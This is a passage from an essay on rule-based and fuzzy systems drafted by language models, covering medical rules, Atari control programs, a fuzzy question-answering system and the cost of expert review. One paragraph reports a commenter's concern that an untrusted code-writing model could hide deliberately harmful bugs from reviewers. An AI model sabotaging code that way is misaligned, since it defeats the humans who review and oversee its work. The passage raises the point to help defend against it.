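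2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667.

The drafted rules for depression scored lower than that. In a separate comparison of seven language model set-ups, the rules from GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 on depression, 0.664. They identified 90 per cent of the people with depression but correctly ruled it out in only 19 per cent of those without it. About 55 per cent of their answers were correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

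Xu and colleagues also tested rule maintenance by simulating a hospital that replaces one set of measurements with another. The language model revised its old rules using 40 new cases. The revised rules had an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for new rules written from the same 40 cases, but accuracy was about 59 per cent with either method.

Fitting weights to rules written by a language model may help. In *RLIE* (2025), a language model writes the rules and logistic regression sets their weights. The better version of RLIE averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy over six text classification tasks, compared with 59.6 per cent for rules generated in one go. But different language models wrote the two sets of rules, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

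A drafted rule can also fit all the known examples and still be wrong. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model had to infer a hidden rule from labelled objects. By the last quarter of the task, it classified 93 per cent of objects correctly, and its answers nearly always agreed with the rule it stated. But that rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for a statistical method designed for such problems. The model tended to combine too many features. A reviewer who checks a rule only on familiar cases could easily miss such an error.

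Few studies compare rules written by language models with rules written by experts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes a similar comparison for procedures that choose which candidates an evolutionary search should combine. On test data, the procedures written by language models did worse than those designed by experts.

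### Programs that play games and control robots

The results are better in simulated control, where a program can test each draft immediately. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs to play six Atari games. Each program receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and speeds, and returns a move. After every game, the language model revises the program based on what happened.

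In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, so the paddle kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle follow the target more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. A person can read these changes and see why they work.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with neural networks trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Even after 20 million training steps, the networks scored lower than the programs on three of the six games and higher on the other three, including Pong. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also reports programs that perform about as well as PPO on two standard control tasks.

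Drafted programs can also adapt to new conditions. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of another game, Flappy Bird, in eight ways. The programs handled four of the changes without modification. Refitting only the numbers in a failed program restored full performance in three of five cases. When gravity pulled upwards, the program needed a different structure.

But the method depends on a good way to score the drafts. In the Atari tests, 72 per cent of games scored below the best program so far in the same run, so most revisions would have been useless without a record of the best one. A score can also reward the wrong thing. A controller for a simulated humanoid earned points by not falling over and ended up slightly behind where it had started. The Atari programs also needed separate software to turn the screen image into a list of objects.

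### When the language model judges whether a rule applies

In all these examples, the language model's work is finished before the rules go into use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System*, instead keep it inside the rules. Their system answers questions using text, images and tables. A typical rule is

IF the question is about history THEN give the answer of a language model prompted to act as a historian.

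A language model judges how far a question is "about history", because no instrument can measure this and so there is no scale on which to draw a membership function. The model picks one of six terms, from "high" to "very low". Another rule decides whether to ask a follow-up question. Finally, the system takes a vote among the rules' answers and uses the six terms to break ties.

One example question is about a target of the drug haloperidol. The system applied rules for biology (strength "upper-medium"), pharmacology ("high") and medicine ("upper-medium"). The pharmacology and medicine rules both gave "Muscarinic acetylcholine receptor M5", which won by two votes to one. The biology rule gave "M5 receptor", which is the same thing, but the system counted it as a different answer.

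The system was more accurate than ten others on all four test collections. It beat the best competitor by 4.1 percentage points on questions about health records and by less than one point on the other three collections. Adding the fuzzy part improved accuracy by 1.9 to 4.4 points. But that part includes the specialised prompts and the follow-up questions as well as the degrees, so it is unclear how much the degrees contributed.

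People can read these rules, but they can't inspect the matching. In the dyeing example, anyone with the curve can calculate that 123 °C is high to degree 0.325. No such calculation explains why a question about haloperidol is "high" in pharmacology, and a slightly different wording might get another term. Wentworth's argument about labels applies here, because the word "pharmacology" means whatever the network responds to. A solver also can't prove anything about such a rule without analysing the language model. These limits may be acceptable for questions in ordinary language, but not for a tank with a pressure gauge.

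### Plain code instead of neural networks

Constructability, proposed in 2024, would extend the use of model-written code far beyond small controllers. AI systems would write plain, readable programs to do what neural networks do now. A language model would submit each change for review as a pull request, as programmers usually do. Other models and people would check the change, and automatic tests and simulations would be used to find faults. Only the reviewed program would go into use, and the powerful model that wrote it would stay in the laboratory.

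The proposers' best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, human programmers raised its rating by more than 700 points, making it far stronger than any human player, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

Their own demonstration was less encouraging. They built a system to recognise one category of flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs, using a readable diagram of the parts of a flower and a small neural network to detect each part. One network detected petals, another detected the central disc, and a third combined their results to recognise flower heads with 85 per cent accuracy. The full system reached 76 per cent in one version of the write-up and 79 per cent in another. Guessing would give 50 per cent. An ordinary neural network of about the same size reached 92 per cent, so the readable system made between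 two and a half and three times as many errors.

It also still used networks to recognise what was in the images, so it wasn't plain code. The proposers had hoped language models would sort the pieces of each image into petals, discs and so on. The models were too unreliable, so people did this by hand.

The most serious objection in the discussion of the proposal was about reviewing the code. A commenter pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmless-looking code that secretly does something harmful. If the model that writes the code can't be trusted, reviewers have to find every bug, because any of them could be deliberate. The commenter suggested strict limits on the code, such as a fixed maximum number of repetitions for every loop. These limits make programs easier to check but restrict what they can do.

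Another commenter thought images were the wrong test and proposed rebuilding a very small language model that writes children's stories. The builders would then have to argue convincingly that the parents and children in the stories always treat each other in a certain way. Nobody in the discussion had tried this.

The more basic objection is that the labour of writing rules was never the main problem. In a separate online debate, one critic argued that rule-based systems fell behind in the 1990s and would not catch up even with decades of further work. Nearly every successful method since then has used huge numbers of fitted parameters. The critic considered methods with so many parameters unsafe because nobody can understand or predict them, but still saw no hope in rules.

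Someone replied that a method doesn't have to work best to be the right choice. If the powerful method is likely to be disastrous and the weaker one isn't, people could agree to use the weaker one. But everyone would have to keep to the agreement, and each developer would gain by breaking it. A factory owner choosing a controller doesn't have this problem and can accept a small loss of performance in return for rules the staff can check.

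The critic's argument fits the evidence on images. People easily recognise a daisy but can't explain how in terms of pixels, and writing rules faster doesn't help with that. The argument is much weaker for tasks whose inputs already have names and numbers. The Atari programs did well once other software had found the ball and the paddle.

### The cost of checking

Language models move most of the labour from writing rules to checking them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a language model took less than seven hours to write 3,408 rules for turning data into sentences. At that speed, writing 1,000 rules takes about two hours. The following estimate of the time needed to review them is illustrative and uses only invented assumptions.

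| Work | Assumption | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read every rule | 5 minutes per rule | 83 |
| Have a second expert read every rule | 5 minutes per rule | 83 |
| Look for conflicts between rules | 1 per cent of the 499,500 pairs overlap, 1 minute per pair | 83 |
| Total | | 250 |

That is more than six weeks of full-time work. Fuzzy rules would take longer, because someone also has to check the curves. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules, so checking 2,000 rules for conflicts alone would take about 333 hours.

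Whether having experts review rules drafted by a language model saves labour depends on how long they would take to write the rules themselves. At LabWizard's 77 seconds per rule, pathologists could write 1,000 rules in 21 hours, so reviewing a model's drafts would waste their time. XCON's rules took about a week each, and at that rate 1,000 rules would take roughly 20 years of work, so even a very careful review would save a great deal of time.

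Reviewers also miss some faulty rules. If 50 of the 1,000 rules are wrong and the reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, ten faulty rules go into use. Fluent, plausible drafts may be especially hard to check, just as a visible formula made large mistakes harder to notice in the apartment experiments.

Checking a sample of the rules takes less work than checking them all, but it only gives an estimate of how many are wrong. Sampling can also take more work than it seems. Garrido-Merchán and Puente calculate that an expert needs to check about 258 facts to be confident about a file's accuracy, but their formula, 200 × ln(400,000), gives about 2,580.

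Computers can do part of the work by listing the pairs of rules that overlap, running every rule on past cases and proving that a small system meets a specification. A second language model can review the drafts, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, as near-copies of a labelling function do in Snorkel.

Experts can also save time by reviewing each rule only when it first affects a real case, as with ripple-down rules. They then never have to read unused rules. However, some rules apply only in emergencies, such as the one that cuts the fuel when a kiln is far too cold, and experts have to check those in advance.
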